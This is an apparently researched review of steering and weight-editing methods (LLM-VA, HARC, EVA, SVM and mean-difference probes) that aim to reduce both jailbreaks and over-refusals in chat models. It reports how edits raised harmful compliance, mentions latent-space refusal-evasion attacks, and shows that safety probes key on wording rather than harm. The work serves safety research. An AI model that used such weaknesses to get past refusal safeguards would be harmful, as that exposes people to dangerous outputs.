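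Steering with the mean difference made the models decline more of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The rate rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The increases were 32, 28 and 18 points with the probe direction, and 7, 9 and 1 with a random direction. The probe direction was clearly worse than the mean difference only in Llama. Cross-validation had chosen $\lambda$ from $3\tau$ up to $32\tau$ for these probes, so some of their directions were already partway to the mean difference.

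Sadeghi and Becker also combined the two directions. They used the probe to flag questions that the model probably couldn't answer, then steered only those along the mean difference. For comparison, they steered without a probe, lowering the strength until this spoiled as many correct answers as the combination did. The combination made the models decline more of the uncertain errors: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma. Much of this benefit could come from steering selectively rather than from the probe itself, since flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token worked better than the probe in Llama.

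Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, also used a probe to decide when to steer. They pushed activations only at tokens on the wrong side of a logistic regression boundary, which preserved general abilities better than pushing at every token. Any edit that makes answering depend on safety has to both detect whether the input is safe and change whether the model answers. A filter suits the first task, but the second may need a different estimator.

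### Earlier comparisons and a reversal for sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio trace the finding that probes make poor steering directions to 2023, when Kenneth Li and colleagues tried to make a model more truthful by steering selected attention heads. Li's team compared the mean difference with the direction from a logistic regression and a direction found without labels, and the mean difference worked much better than either. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found the same for truth in the residual stream, using test data from new sources. However, their mean differences were worse probes than logistic regression in a model with 7 billion parameters and about as good in larger ones.

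Bajwa and Poesio made the comparison for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, using three steering directions. They computed the first two, a mean difference and a logistic direction, from activations averaged over tokens. The third was a logistic direction with token weights learned during training. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered the model's activations on it and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. A score of 0 means steering didn't change the answer, and 1 means it changed the answer as much as a real example of the behaviour would.

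For high-stakes situations in real conversations, the strongest push with the mean difference scored 1.34, compared with 0.68 for the logistic direction with learned weights and 0.32 for the plain logistic direction. The order was the same for deception but changed for sycophancy. On arithmetic questions, the direction with learned weights reached 0.77, while the mean difference behaved erratically and fell to −0.92 at half the maximum strength. The plain logistic direction stayed within 0.07 of zero.

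The reversal may be due more to the choice of tokens than to the estimator. In the sycophancy data, a sycophantic reply and a candid one differ mainly in the last word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. The learned weights are concentrated on that word. A mean difference from the last token alone was the best detector of sycophancy on the arithmetic questions, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with it.

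The reversal also depends on how success is measured. When the model wrote its own replies, a second model rated their sycophancy from 1 to 10. The mean difference at half the maximum strength raised this rating from about 1 to 9.42, although it had scored −0.92 on the other test at the same strength. Neither logistic direction changed the rating much. But the mean difference also lowered coherence to 4.17 out of 10, so it may have produced sycophantic replies partly by damaging the text.

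The strength of the pushes may have favoured the mean difference throughout. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that one unit would move the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. Only a push along the mean difference can do this exactly. A push at an angle $\theta$ to it can only match the two averages' scores along the push direction, which takes a length of $\|\Delta\mu\|\cos\theta$. At 75 degrees, this push is about a quarter as long as the mean difference, and its component along the mean difference is only 7% as long. Comparing directions at the same level of side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did, avoids this disadvantage.

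### When the choice of estimator hardly matters

In some experiments, the two directions are nearly the same. Herbster and colleagues compared logistic directions with mean differences at every layer of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They averaged hidden states over whole replies that the models wrote under opposite system prompts.

| Trait | Model | Average cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
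| Compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 11° |
| Honesty | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 37° |

When the two directions are only 8 degrees apart, it matters little which one a researcher pushes along. Herbster and colleagues attribute the larger angle for honesty in Qwen to greater overlap between the classes, which makes the classifier rotate its boundary to reduce errors. They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. That may be true for classification, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that rotating away from the mean difference can weaken steering.

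A probe that separates the classes well can still point in a very different direction from the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 but were 63 to 76 degrees from it. The kind of data probably explains much of the contrast. Averaging over a whole reply removes much of the variation between tokens, and paired prompts keep the topic the same in both classes, so a classifier has less noise to cancel. Regularisation may also contribute, since a strong penalty pulls a logistic direction towards the mean difference.

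How well examples separate along the mean difference may be a better guide to whether steering will work than a probe's accuracy. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with mean differences on 36 datasets about behaviour and personality, and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose examples separated well along that direction. When examples separate poorly along the mean difference, an SVM may still classify them accurately by cancelling variation that the mean difference leaves in, but that accuracy is not evidence that pushing along the SVM normal would work.

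### Erasing a concept with an SVM normal

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested linear SVM directions, but in image models and by erasing concepts instead of adding them. The researchers ablated each direction from an image's final representation, and a small network then classified the image from the result.

One test used photographs of faces labelled with 39 attributes, such as smiling, and the network classified each person as male or female. Erasing an attribute should not affect photographs that lack it. In the image model DINOv2, erasing the SVM normal changed accuracy on those photographs by an average of 0.02 percentage points, while erasing the mean difference changed it by 15.3. The SVM also detected the attributes better, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.83.

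A second test overlaid words on pictures to mislead the image model SigLIP, then measured how much of the lost accuracy remained after erasing the overlay's direction. For cat pictures with the word "husky", erasing the SVM normal left 39% of the loss, and erasing the mean difference left 11%. For goldfish pictures with the word "church", they left 69% and 19%. Erasing the SVM normal caused less damage elsewhere but removed less of the unwanted effect.

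The four-prompt example has the same trade-off. Erasing the component along $(1,-1)$ moves each prompt by only 0.7 units, but it only reduces the distance between the class averages from 2 units to 1.4. Erasing the first coordinate makes the two classes identical, but it moves the prompts by 2 to 4 units and destroys whatever else that coordinate contained.

If erasing a direction does little damage elsewhere, that is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept. In the test with faces, another method caused less damage than the SVM, at 0.01 points, although its vector for each attribute was almost identical to its vector for some other attribute. Erasing a direction along which hidden states barely vary does little harm because it barely changes them. Steering adds a vector of a chosen length however little the hidden states normally vary along it, so the SVM's good results on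 damage may not carry over to steering.

### What a test on refusal would need

The evidence on refusal is mixed. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear SVMs predict refusal more accurately than mean differences do. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that adjusting the mean difference for covariance gave finer control over refusals on sensitive topics and generalised better across prompts. That would fit Sadeghi and Becker's finding that an intermediate direction sometimes steers best. But the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared all had much the same effect, despite the wide angles between them. If refusal is this insensitive to direction, the choice of estimator may mainly affect how strong a push has to be.

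A direct test would fit SVM normals and mean differences to the same prompts, at the same token and sublayer. It should rescale the activations and then try several values of $C$. The angle between each normal and the mean difference would show at which sublayers the two directions differ enough to compare, and the split-half check described earlier would show how much of that angle is noise.

The researcher would then steer both toward and away from refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does this with a mean-difference vector, adding it on harmless instructions to induce refusals and subtracting it on harmful ones to prevent them. The test should also measure over-refusals on XSTest. A stronger push toward refusal usually reduces jailbreaks but increases over-refusals, so the fairest test compares jailbreak rates at the same over-refusal rate and, separately, at the same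 side effect on neutral text, with a random direction as a baseline.

Both estimators could also be inadequate. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions didn't fully capture refusal in general contexts, as opposed to refusal for safety reasons. The test should therefore include at least one method that uses several directions.

For LLM-VA, the simplest comparison would replace the SVM normals with mean differences and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' control with randomly rotated vectors can show that the direction matters, but not that an SVM is the best way to find it.

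## Rewriting weights so that answering depends on input safety

Unlike ordinary steering, which adds the same vector for every prompt, LLM-VA makes an adjustment that depends on the input. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the last weight matrix of each selected sublayer so that its output along the answer vector is proportional to the original matrix's output along the benign vector.

### The edit to a single sublayer

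Let the row vector $x$ hold a sublayer's internal activations for one token, just before its last weight matrix $W$. The sublayer adds $o=xW$ to the residual stream. In an MLP sublayer of Llama-3.1-8B, $W$ converts 14,336 activations into 4,096 outputs. Call $o\cdot v_a$ the sublayer's answer score and $o\cdot v_b$ its benign score. Zhang and colleagues look for a change $\Delta$ to the weights that makes the new answer score a fixed multiple of the old benign score:

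$$x(W+\Delta)v_a=r\,xWv_b\quad\text{for every }x,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b}.$$

Here $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the two scores over the training prompts. The equation can hold for every $x$ only if

$$\Delta v_a=rWv_b-Wv_a .$$

Many matrices satisfy this, and Zhang and colleagues choose the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. Call the right-hand side $c$. Row $j$ of $\Delta$ must have a dot product of $c_j$ with $v_a$, and the shortest such row is $c_j v_a^{\top}$. Any other solution adds a component perpendicular to $v_a$, which makes the row longer without changing the dot product. Stacking the rows gives

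$$\Delta=(rWv_b-Wv_a)\,v_a^{\top}.$$

Every row is a multiple of the same vector, so $\Delta$ has rank one. The sublayer's new output is

$$o'=o-(o\cdot v_a)\,v_a+r\,(o\cdot v_b)\,v_a .$$

The second term removes the output's component along the answer vector $v_a$, and the third puts the scaled benign score in its place. Everything perpendicular to $v_a$ stays the same, including the benign score if the two vectors are perpendicular. At other angles the edit also changes the benign score, but the derivation still holds without the near-orthogonality that Zhang and colleagues reported.

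The edit minimises only the change to the weights. Because the requirement covers every possible input, it fixes how much the answer score changes for ordinary questions as well as harmful ones, and nothing in the formula preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text. The edited matrix also acts at every token, although the SVMs learn from only one vector per prompt. It therefore affects each step of an arithmetic solution, where the "benign score" may have nothing to do with safety.

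### What the edit removes

Suppose that $W$ is the two-dimensional identity matrix, $v_a=(1,0)$, $v_b=(0,1)$ and $r=1$. Then

$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the input $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(x_2,x_2)$. Imagine that the model answers whenever the first coordinate of the output is positive. The table shows the effect on five prompts.

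| Prompt | Output before | Output after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | $(3,2)$ | $(2,2)$ | none |
| Harmless, refused | $(-2,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | now answered |
| Harmful, answered | $(2,-1)$ | $(-1,-1)$ | now refused |
| Harmful, refused | $(-3,-2)$ | $(-2,-2)$ | none |
| Harmful, refused, but with a positive benign score | $(-3,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | now answered |

The edit corrects both kinds of failure in the second and third rows, which no constant push could do. But it also removes the old answer signal $x_1$, and with it any refusal that did not rely on the benign score. In the last row, the benign vector misclassifies a harmful request. The model refused this request before the edit, but afterwards the misclassification leads to a jailbreak.

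Models also have good reasons to refuse that are unrelated to harm. For example, Joad and colleagues found a refusal direction for questions with missing information. If the answer vector includes part of that signal, the edit removes that part too.

A real model keeps some of the old signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, 22 of the 64 sublayers keep their original weights and can still write to the answer direction, and other directions can also cause refusals. The equation therefore guarantees only that one sublayer's answer score depends on its benign score. Experiments are needed to test whether the model's replies also depend on it.

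### The ratio of standard deviations

The ratio $r$ keeps the new answer scores about as large as the old ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for a sublayer's answer scores and 0.5 for its benign scores. Copying the benign scores directly would cut the spread along $v_a$ to a quarter. With $r=4$, the new answer scores have a standard deviation of $4\times0.5=2$, the same as before. Zhang and colleagues write that the ratio ensures positive answer scores for harmless inputs and negative ones for harmful inputs, but any positive $r$ would do that, because it changes only the size of the scores and not their sign.

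The weight update matches the spread of the old answer scores but not their average, which probably explains what Zhang and colleagues call automatic adaptation. LLM-VA mainly reduced over-refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, which had refused most of the test prompts, and jailbreaks in Mistral-7B, which had answered most of them. A model that refuses most prompts should have mostly negative answer scores, while benign scores should be positive for about half the training prompts, because half of them are harmless. Replacing the answer scores with benign scores therefore pushes such a model towards answering and pushes a model that answers nearly everything towards refusing.

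### Why the edit takes up to 30 rounds

Repeating the edit has an effect because Zhang and colleagues refit the SVMs each time. With the same two perpendicular vectors, a repeat would change nothing, since the answer score would already equal $r$ times the benign score.

In the two-dimensional example, every output after the edit lies on the line through the origin and $(1,1)$. The normal of an SVM without a bias is a weighted sum of the outputs, so both refitted normals also lie on that line. If the model now answers exactly the prompts with positive $x_2$, the method has "aligned" the answer and benign vectors in the sense that they coincide, $r$ equals 1 and the next $\Delta$ is zero.

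Convergence takes longer in a full model because each edit changes the inputs to later sublayers, making their fitted vectors outdated. Each round therefore refits both vectors for every sublayer, recomputes the layer scores and edits the selected sublayers again. The procedure stops after 30 rounds, or earlier if F1 on the validation prompts hasn't improved for three rounds, and keeps the version with the best validation F1.

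The effect of additional rounds varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B improved quickly and levelled off at around round 19. Phi-4-4B peaked at round 19 and then got worse. Qwen3-14B was still improving at round 30 and kept improving when Zhang and colleagues extended the run to 60.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-modification and think smaller and weaker models are more susceptible to it. The formula suggests one way this could happen. When $v_a$ and $v_b$ are perpendicular, an edit removes one independent dimension from what the sublayer can write. Thirty rounds with shifting vectors could remove up to 30 dimensions. That is a small share of several thousand, but the SVMs identified them as informative about the model's behaviour. The edits also have no natural stopping point while the two sets of labels disagree, so if the judge mislabels some replies, the procedure will keep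 changing weights to correct mistakes the model didn't make.

They also use over-modification to explain why LLM-VA did not achieve the best F1 on Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-4B and Phi-4-4B. This doesn't fit easily with their selection rule, which keeps the round with the best validation F1 and so should discard later, damaged versions. The rule can still fail because validation F1 is noisy with only 50 validation prompts per dataset.

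### Results on the original benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested LLM-VA on 12 chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.77, and LLM-VA did best on 8 of the 12 models. The initial 0.56 is below the 0.67 that a model would get by answering everything, partly because the researchers had selected prompts that caused failures.

LLM-VA's reported F1 was 11.45% higher than that of AlphaSteer, the best baseline. AlphaSteer learns a steering vector that varies with the input and is close to zero for ordinary harmless prompts. SCANS, another baseline, first estimates from the hidden states whether a prompt is harmful, then steers towards or away from refusal. VectorSteer, the simplest baseline, changes only the size of the component along the answer vector.

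Zhang and colleagues describe LLM-VA as the first vector steering method to address both jailbreaks and over-refusals. That is debatable, because several earlier methods also adjust their steering to the prompt. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer adjusts its strength using both a harmfulness direction and a rejection direction, and CAST steers only when the hidden states meet a condition. LLM-VA's more distinctive advantage is that it produces an ordinary set of weights that any standard hosting service can load, whereas these earlier methods have to intervene while the model runs.

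Zhang and colleagues measured side effects on five language classification tasks and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. LLM-VA kept 95.92% of the original performance on average, compared with 94.50% for AlphaSteer and 89.74% for VectorSteer. Most models kept over 97% on the classification tasks but only 91.60% on GSM8K. Because the edit acts on every token, it has many opportunities to cause an error in a long calculation. Performance fell most in Phi-4-4B, Phi-3.5-4B and Mistral-7B, the three models that Zhang and colleagues considered over-modified.

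SCANS damaged performance far more than any other method in these tests, but the settings may be partly responsible. Zhang and colleagues used default settings for the baselines, or those of a similar model where a model had none, but set LLM-VA's number of sublayers separately for each model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, also ran SCANS on Qwen2.5-7B. On five general benchmarks, it scored within four percentage points of a method that only removes a refusal vector. On Llama-3-8B, SCANS did better than the other two training-free baselines on all five over-refusal benchmarks. The tasks and Llama version differ from those in the LLM-VA experiments, but the results suggest that SCANS can work considerably better than it did there.

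### How precise the results are

The test set has 50 prompts from each of four datasets, so a rate near 50% on one dataset has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. F1 uses all 200 prompts and is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.03 for a model that answers 80% of the harmless prompts and 30% of the harmful ones. An average gain of 0.21 over 12 models is much too large to be sampling noise. But a lead of a few hundredths over a baseline on a single model could be noise, so the count of 8 out of 12 could easily change with a new sample.

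Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure once, with one random seed, and acknowledge that they did no significance tests. Sampling added no noise to the replies, but splitting the prompts differently into training, validation and test sets could still change the vectors, the stopping point and the final model.

The same judge model, Qwen3-Guard-Gen-8B, provided the answer labels for training and scored the final replies. If it tends to label cautious partial answers as refusals, for example, the answer vector will reflect that tendency, and the edited model will score higher for matching it. Training needs consistent labels, but a second judge, or people reading a sample of replies, could have scored the final models.

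### The distortion test

To check whether the SVM normals matter, Zhang and colleagues replaced both vectors with random ones at a fixed angle to the originals and ran the method again. At 30 degrees, F1 fell by 5.40% on average. At 60 degrees it fell for all 12 models, and at 90 degrees it fell by 24.82%. Average F1 at 90 degrees was therefore between about 0.52 and 0.58, depending on whether 24.82% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Both values are close to the unmodified models' 0.56, so editing along arbitrary directions brings little or no benefit.

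The test at 90 degrees also suggests that selecting prompts for failure contributed little to the main result. Almost any disturbance might seem to help on such prompts, because there are more mistakes to correct than right answers to spoil.

The test doesn't compare the SVM normal with plausible alternatives, most importantly the mean difference. A random vector 30 degrees from the original still has 87% of its length along it, and the rest probably has little to do with refusal. The mean difference can be much further from the SVM normal, but the difference between them isn't random, so it could do better or worse than a random vector at the same angle. SVMs fitted to shuffled labels would also be a harder control than random vectors, because their normals would be made from the model's own hidden states. The test also changed both vectors together, so we can't tell from the results whether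 the answer vector or the benign vector needs to be more accurate.

Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* provides some indirect evidence. They steered four chat models to reduce over-refusal, using either a mean difference or the weights of a linear probe as the steering direction. They built both directions from examples that included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would keep refusing those. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the mean difference first in each cell. Safety is 100% minus the harm score from a judge model.

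| Model | Harmless PHTest prompts answered | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | +8 / +10 | +15 / +32 | −4 / −10 | −28 / −30 |
| Qwen, 7B | +10 / +10 | +34 / +38 | −2 / −3 | −16 / −14 |
| Llama, 3B | +32 / +29 | +31 / +25 | −8 / −8 | −15 / −8 |
| Gemma, 2B | +18 / +11 | +19 / +15 | +4 / +4 | −16 / −12 |

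Neither direction was consistently better. The largest difference was in the 8B Llama model, where the probe direction made the model answer more harmless prompts but also reduced safety more. If LLM-VA behaves similarly, replacing the SVM normal with the mean difference might have little effect on F1. However, this comparison did not use an SVM probe or edit the model's weights.

Mean differences can certainly work in weight edits. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, computed a unit vector $\hat s$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream, once and without refitting, by

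$$W\leftarrow W+\alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^{\top},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average row of $W$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In this formula $W$ multiplies its input from the left, so the edit adds $\hat s$ in proportion to the average coordinate of the sublayer's output. Nothing in the formula makes the push larger for harmful prompts.

On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.8% to 1.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on general benchmarks mostly moved by less than a percentage point. Compliance with ordinary instructions fell from 100% to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 98.6% to 91.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model tested. Ordinary instructions rarely provoke over-refusal, so these compliance rates don't show whether the method avoids the usual trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and over-refusing. Still, a single rank-one edit along a mean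 difference can greatly reduce jailbreaks without SVMs or 30 rounds of fitting. Zhang and colleagues have released the code for LLM-VA, so testing it with mean differences should be fairly easy.

### Transfer to new benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the edited models on prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and AdvBench, none of which they had used for training. Average F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.73, much less than the rise from 0.56 to 0.77 on the original benchmarks. The two Phi-4 models account for all of the gain on these prompts. Average F1 for the other ten models fell slightly, from 0.727 to 0.720.

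The table shows the six models with the largest changes in F1 or in harmful answers on AdvBench. Each cell gives the figure before and after the edit.

| Model | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful OR-Bench prompts answered | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-4B | 0.6% → 0.6% | 2.1% → 7.6% | 58.8% → 18.7% | 17.7% → 11.6% | 0.63 → 0.88 |
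| Phi-4-15B | 0.2% → 0.8% | 4.0% → 3.8% | 72.7% → 53.4% | 17.1% → 11.6% | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58% → 7.69% | 3.1% → 5.8% | 48.2% → 46.9% | 16.6% → 6.6% | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 2.1% → 6.5% | 4.9% → 6.4% | 45.5% → 43.2% | 13.3% → 12.7% | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.4% → 27.3% | 48.7% → 17.3% | 7.3% → 37.3% | 3.9% → 10.5% | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% → 4.8% | 4.4% → 3.1% | 40.3% → 51.9% | 7.2% → 11.1% | 0.77 → 0.68 |

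Phi-4-4B is the clearest success. It refused far fewer harmless prompts and answered no more of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, although it answered more of those in OR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues had listed it among the models for which LLM-VA did not give the best F1 on the original benchmarks, so results on those benchmarks predict transfer poorly.

Although Llama-3.1-8B's F1 did not change, the model answered 40 of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests after the edit, up from 3 before. AdvBench consists mostly of blunt requests that safety-trained models nearly always refuse. The rate of harmful answers on it rose in 9 of the 12 models, stayed the same in 2 and fell only in Mistral. We would expect this pattern from the last row of the two-dimensional example, because replacing an already reliable refusal signal with the benign score can only introduce mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not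 test this explanation. One way to test it would be to check whether the 40 requests have positive benign scores.

The edit lowered Mistral's F1 even though it halved the model's harmful answers on AdvBench and cut them by nearly two thirds on OR-Bench. F1 fell because the model also refused many more harmless prompts, and F1 is more sensitive to over-refusals here. About 88% of the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, so its labels largely determine the score. Many of those labels are debatable, so some of the new "over-refusals" may be defensible.

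None of the baselines beat the unmodified models' average F1 of 0.70 on the new benchmarks. AlphaSteer scored 0.69, SCANS 0.64 and VectorSteer 0.54. AlphaSteer+, a variant that Zhang and colleagues designed to preserve behaviour on prompts the model already handled correctly, also scored 0.70. They conclude that current steering methods may need separate treatment for different tasks or domains.

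### Reasoning models, larger models and attacks

LLM-VA is hard to apply to models that reason at length before they answer. The decision to answer may form during the reasoning, so the researcher has to generate that text before recording any vectors, which takes a lot of compute. The reasoning also varies from run to run, which makes the vectors less reliable. This is a serious restriction because most of the strongest models now reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues tested models only up to about 14 billion parameters, and they expect models of 70 billion or more might need different settings.

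The edit is permanent and does not adapt to new kinds of attack, so Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating it periodically. A more basic problem is that LLM-VA's approach suits disguises that suppress refusal while the model still detects the harm, but not those that prevent detection. When the harm goes undetected, making answers depend more on the benign score gives no protection and removes whatever independent protection the old answer signal provided.

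Goyal and Daumé's results give another reason to test this. Steering left safety on plain harmful requests within 10 percentage points of its original level, but lowered it by up to 30 points when they added a jailbreak prompt, even though they had tried to preserve refusals. LLM-VA has had some testing of this kind, because one part of S-Eval contains disguised requests, but those prompts come from the same source as its training data.

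### Later methods that link harm and refusal

Chua and colleagues pursued the same goal through training. Their method, HARC, uses mean differences for harm and refusal and adjusts the model with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the hidden states and the two directions. The training penalises

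$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is zero once both cosines reach a margin $m$. For harmless prompts, it penalises any positive value of either cosine. The refusal signal therefore doesn't have to be replaced by the harm signal, as in LLM-VA. The model learns to produce both.

HARC also addresses two of LLM-VA's weaknesses. A separate term keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original ones, which LLM-VA's minimum-norm edit doesn't do. Training also covers the first 32 tokens of the reply as well as the prompt, because Chua and colleagues found that models often detect harmful content while writing it, even after missing it in the request. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, HARC recomputes the directions as the model changes, but it blends each new estimate with the previous one so that the target moves gradually.

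The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B, and over-refusals fell below the original models' level. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, which could account for some of the improvement.

*EVA* (2026) also uses a closed-form weight update, but targets only particular harmful inputs. It finds the internal activations those inputs produce, then optimises a safer output for each. A least-squares formula changes the MLP weights to produce those outputs while preserving the model's existing knowledge, and spreads the change over several layers so that none of them changes much. LLM-VA could similarly require the new answer score only on prompts where the model fails, and penalise changes on the rest. That might have kept more of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on AdvBench, but LLM-VA could no longer use its simple rank-one formula.

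## What the probes have learned: harm, wording or several things at once

LLM-VA makes a model's answers depend on the benign vector, so it matters what that vector responds to. Zhang and colleagues took all their harmful prompts from S-Eval and their harmless ones from other sources, so an SVM could separate the classes by how S-Eval's prompts are written. Validation prompts from the same sources wouldn't reveal this.

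### Familiar prompts and new ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied this problem with an SVM on the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was always above 98% when the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts.

They then trained the SVM on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested it on datasets not used in training. Of the test datasets, Dolly contains harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones. The table shows the share of prompts in each test dataset that the SVM labelled harmful, for three of the models.

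| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTails | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

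The 43.4% for Qwen2.5-14B was the best result on either harmful dataset for any of the seven models.

The SVM's threshold may be too high for the new data, but that can't fully explain these figures, because in 14 of the 28 comparisons the SVM flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. If the scores for Dolly and AdvBench were normally distributed with equal spread, the last row would imply an AUROC of about 0.24, much worse than guessing, and the first row about 0.73.

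An AUROC that low suggests the probe learned a cue that tends to rank harmful prompts below harmless ones on new data. Sentence form is a likely candidate, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that classified questions as harmful would do very well in training and then miss nearly all of AdvBench. Adding harmless questions to the training data would test this explanation.

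Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so these counts are nearly enough to tell the datasets apart. This doesn't show that the SVM relies on the same words, since two classifiers can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Comparing the SVM's mistakes on new datasets with those of naive Bayes would be more informative.

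### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". An SVM trained on the original prompts should have labelled the cleaned versions harmless, but it labelled 63% to 92% of them harmful across three models and four harmful datasets.

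GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the form. The share of prompts labelled correctly rose from 21% to 96–98% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 26–37% to nearly 100% in Qwen2.5-14B. In Gemma-3-4B it rose from about 24% to 83% for AdvBench and 91% for HarmBench.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench fill three cells of a two-by-two design. Each cell gives the share of prompts labelled harmful.

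| | Original sentence form | New sentence form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | nearly 100% | not tested |
| Harmless content | 79% | 4% |

Sentence form clearly had a large effect. Content also had some effect, since removing the harm lowered the share from nearly 100% to 79%. The missing case, harmful prompts in a different sentence form, matters most for safety because if the probe relies mainly on form, it should often miss harmful prompts that have been paraphrased.

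GPT-4o may also have left its own cues in the prompts it rewrote. Zhou and colleagues' probes could tell prompts written by GPT-4 from prompts written by Claude, so the paraphrases may have looked harmless partly because a language model wrote them. The cleaned prompts are also unusual because GPT-4o had to replace words with ones that looked or sounded similar. It would help to know whether the chat models classify the cleaned prompts as harmless, but Wang and colleagues only tested them on the original prompts.

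The probes also relied on vocabulary. They wrongly flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process". A benign vector with this weakness would be a poor basis for reducing over-refusals, because it would label as harmful the prompts that a model should stop refusing.

### The same weakness at other layers and with other classifiers

Changing the layer helped only a little. With Alpaca and BeaverTails as training data, the SVM caught these shares of AdvBench's harmful prompts:

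| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

Probe accuracy on familiar data was already 94% to 98% at the first layer. In Llama, choosing between the middle and last layers by this accuracy would have favored the middle layer (99.6% versus 99.5%), even though the probe at the last layer detected 10 percentage points more of the unseen harmful prompts.

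Wang and colleagues also compared the SVM with logistic regression and a small neural network on Gemma-3-4B. All three were 99% accurate on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% accurate on cleaned prompts. The neural network scored 90.2% on paraphrased prompts, compared with the SVM's 82.7%. Safety training did not solve the problem either. The SVM caught slightly more of AdvBench in the base versions of Llama and Qwen than in their chat versions, while for Gemma it caught slightly more in the chat version.

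Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments don't establish this, because all the classifiers were trained on data in which harmful and harmless prompts also differed in source, form and vocabulary.

### Finding a better direction in the same hidden states

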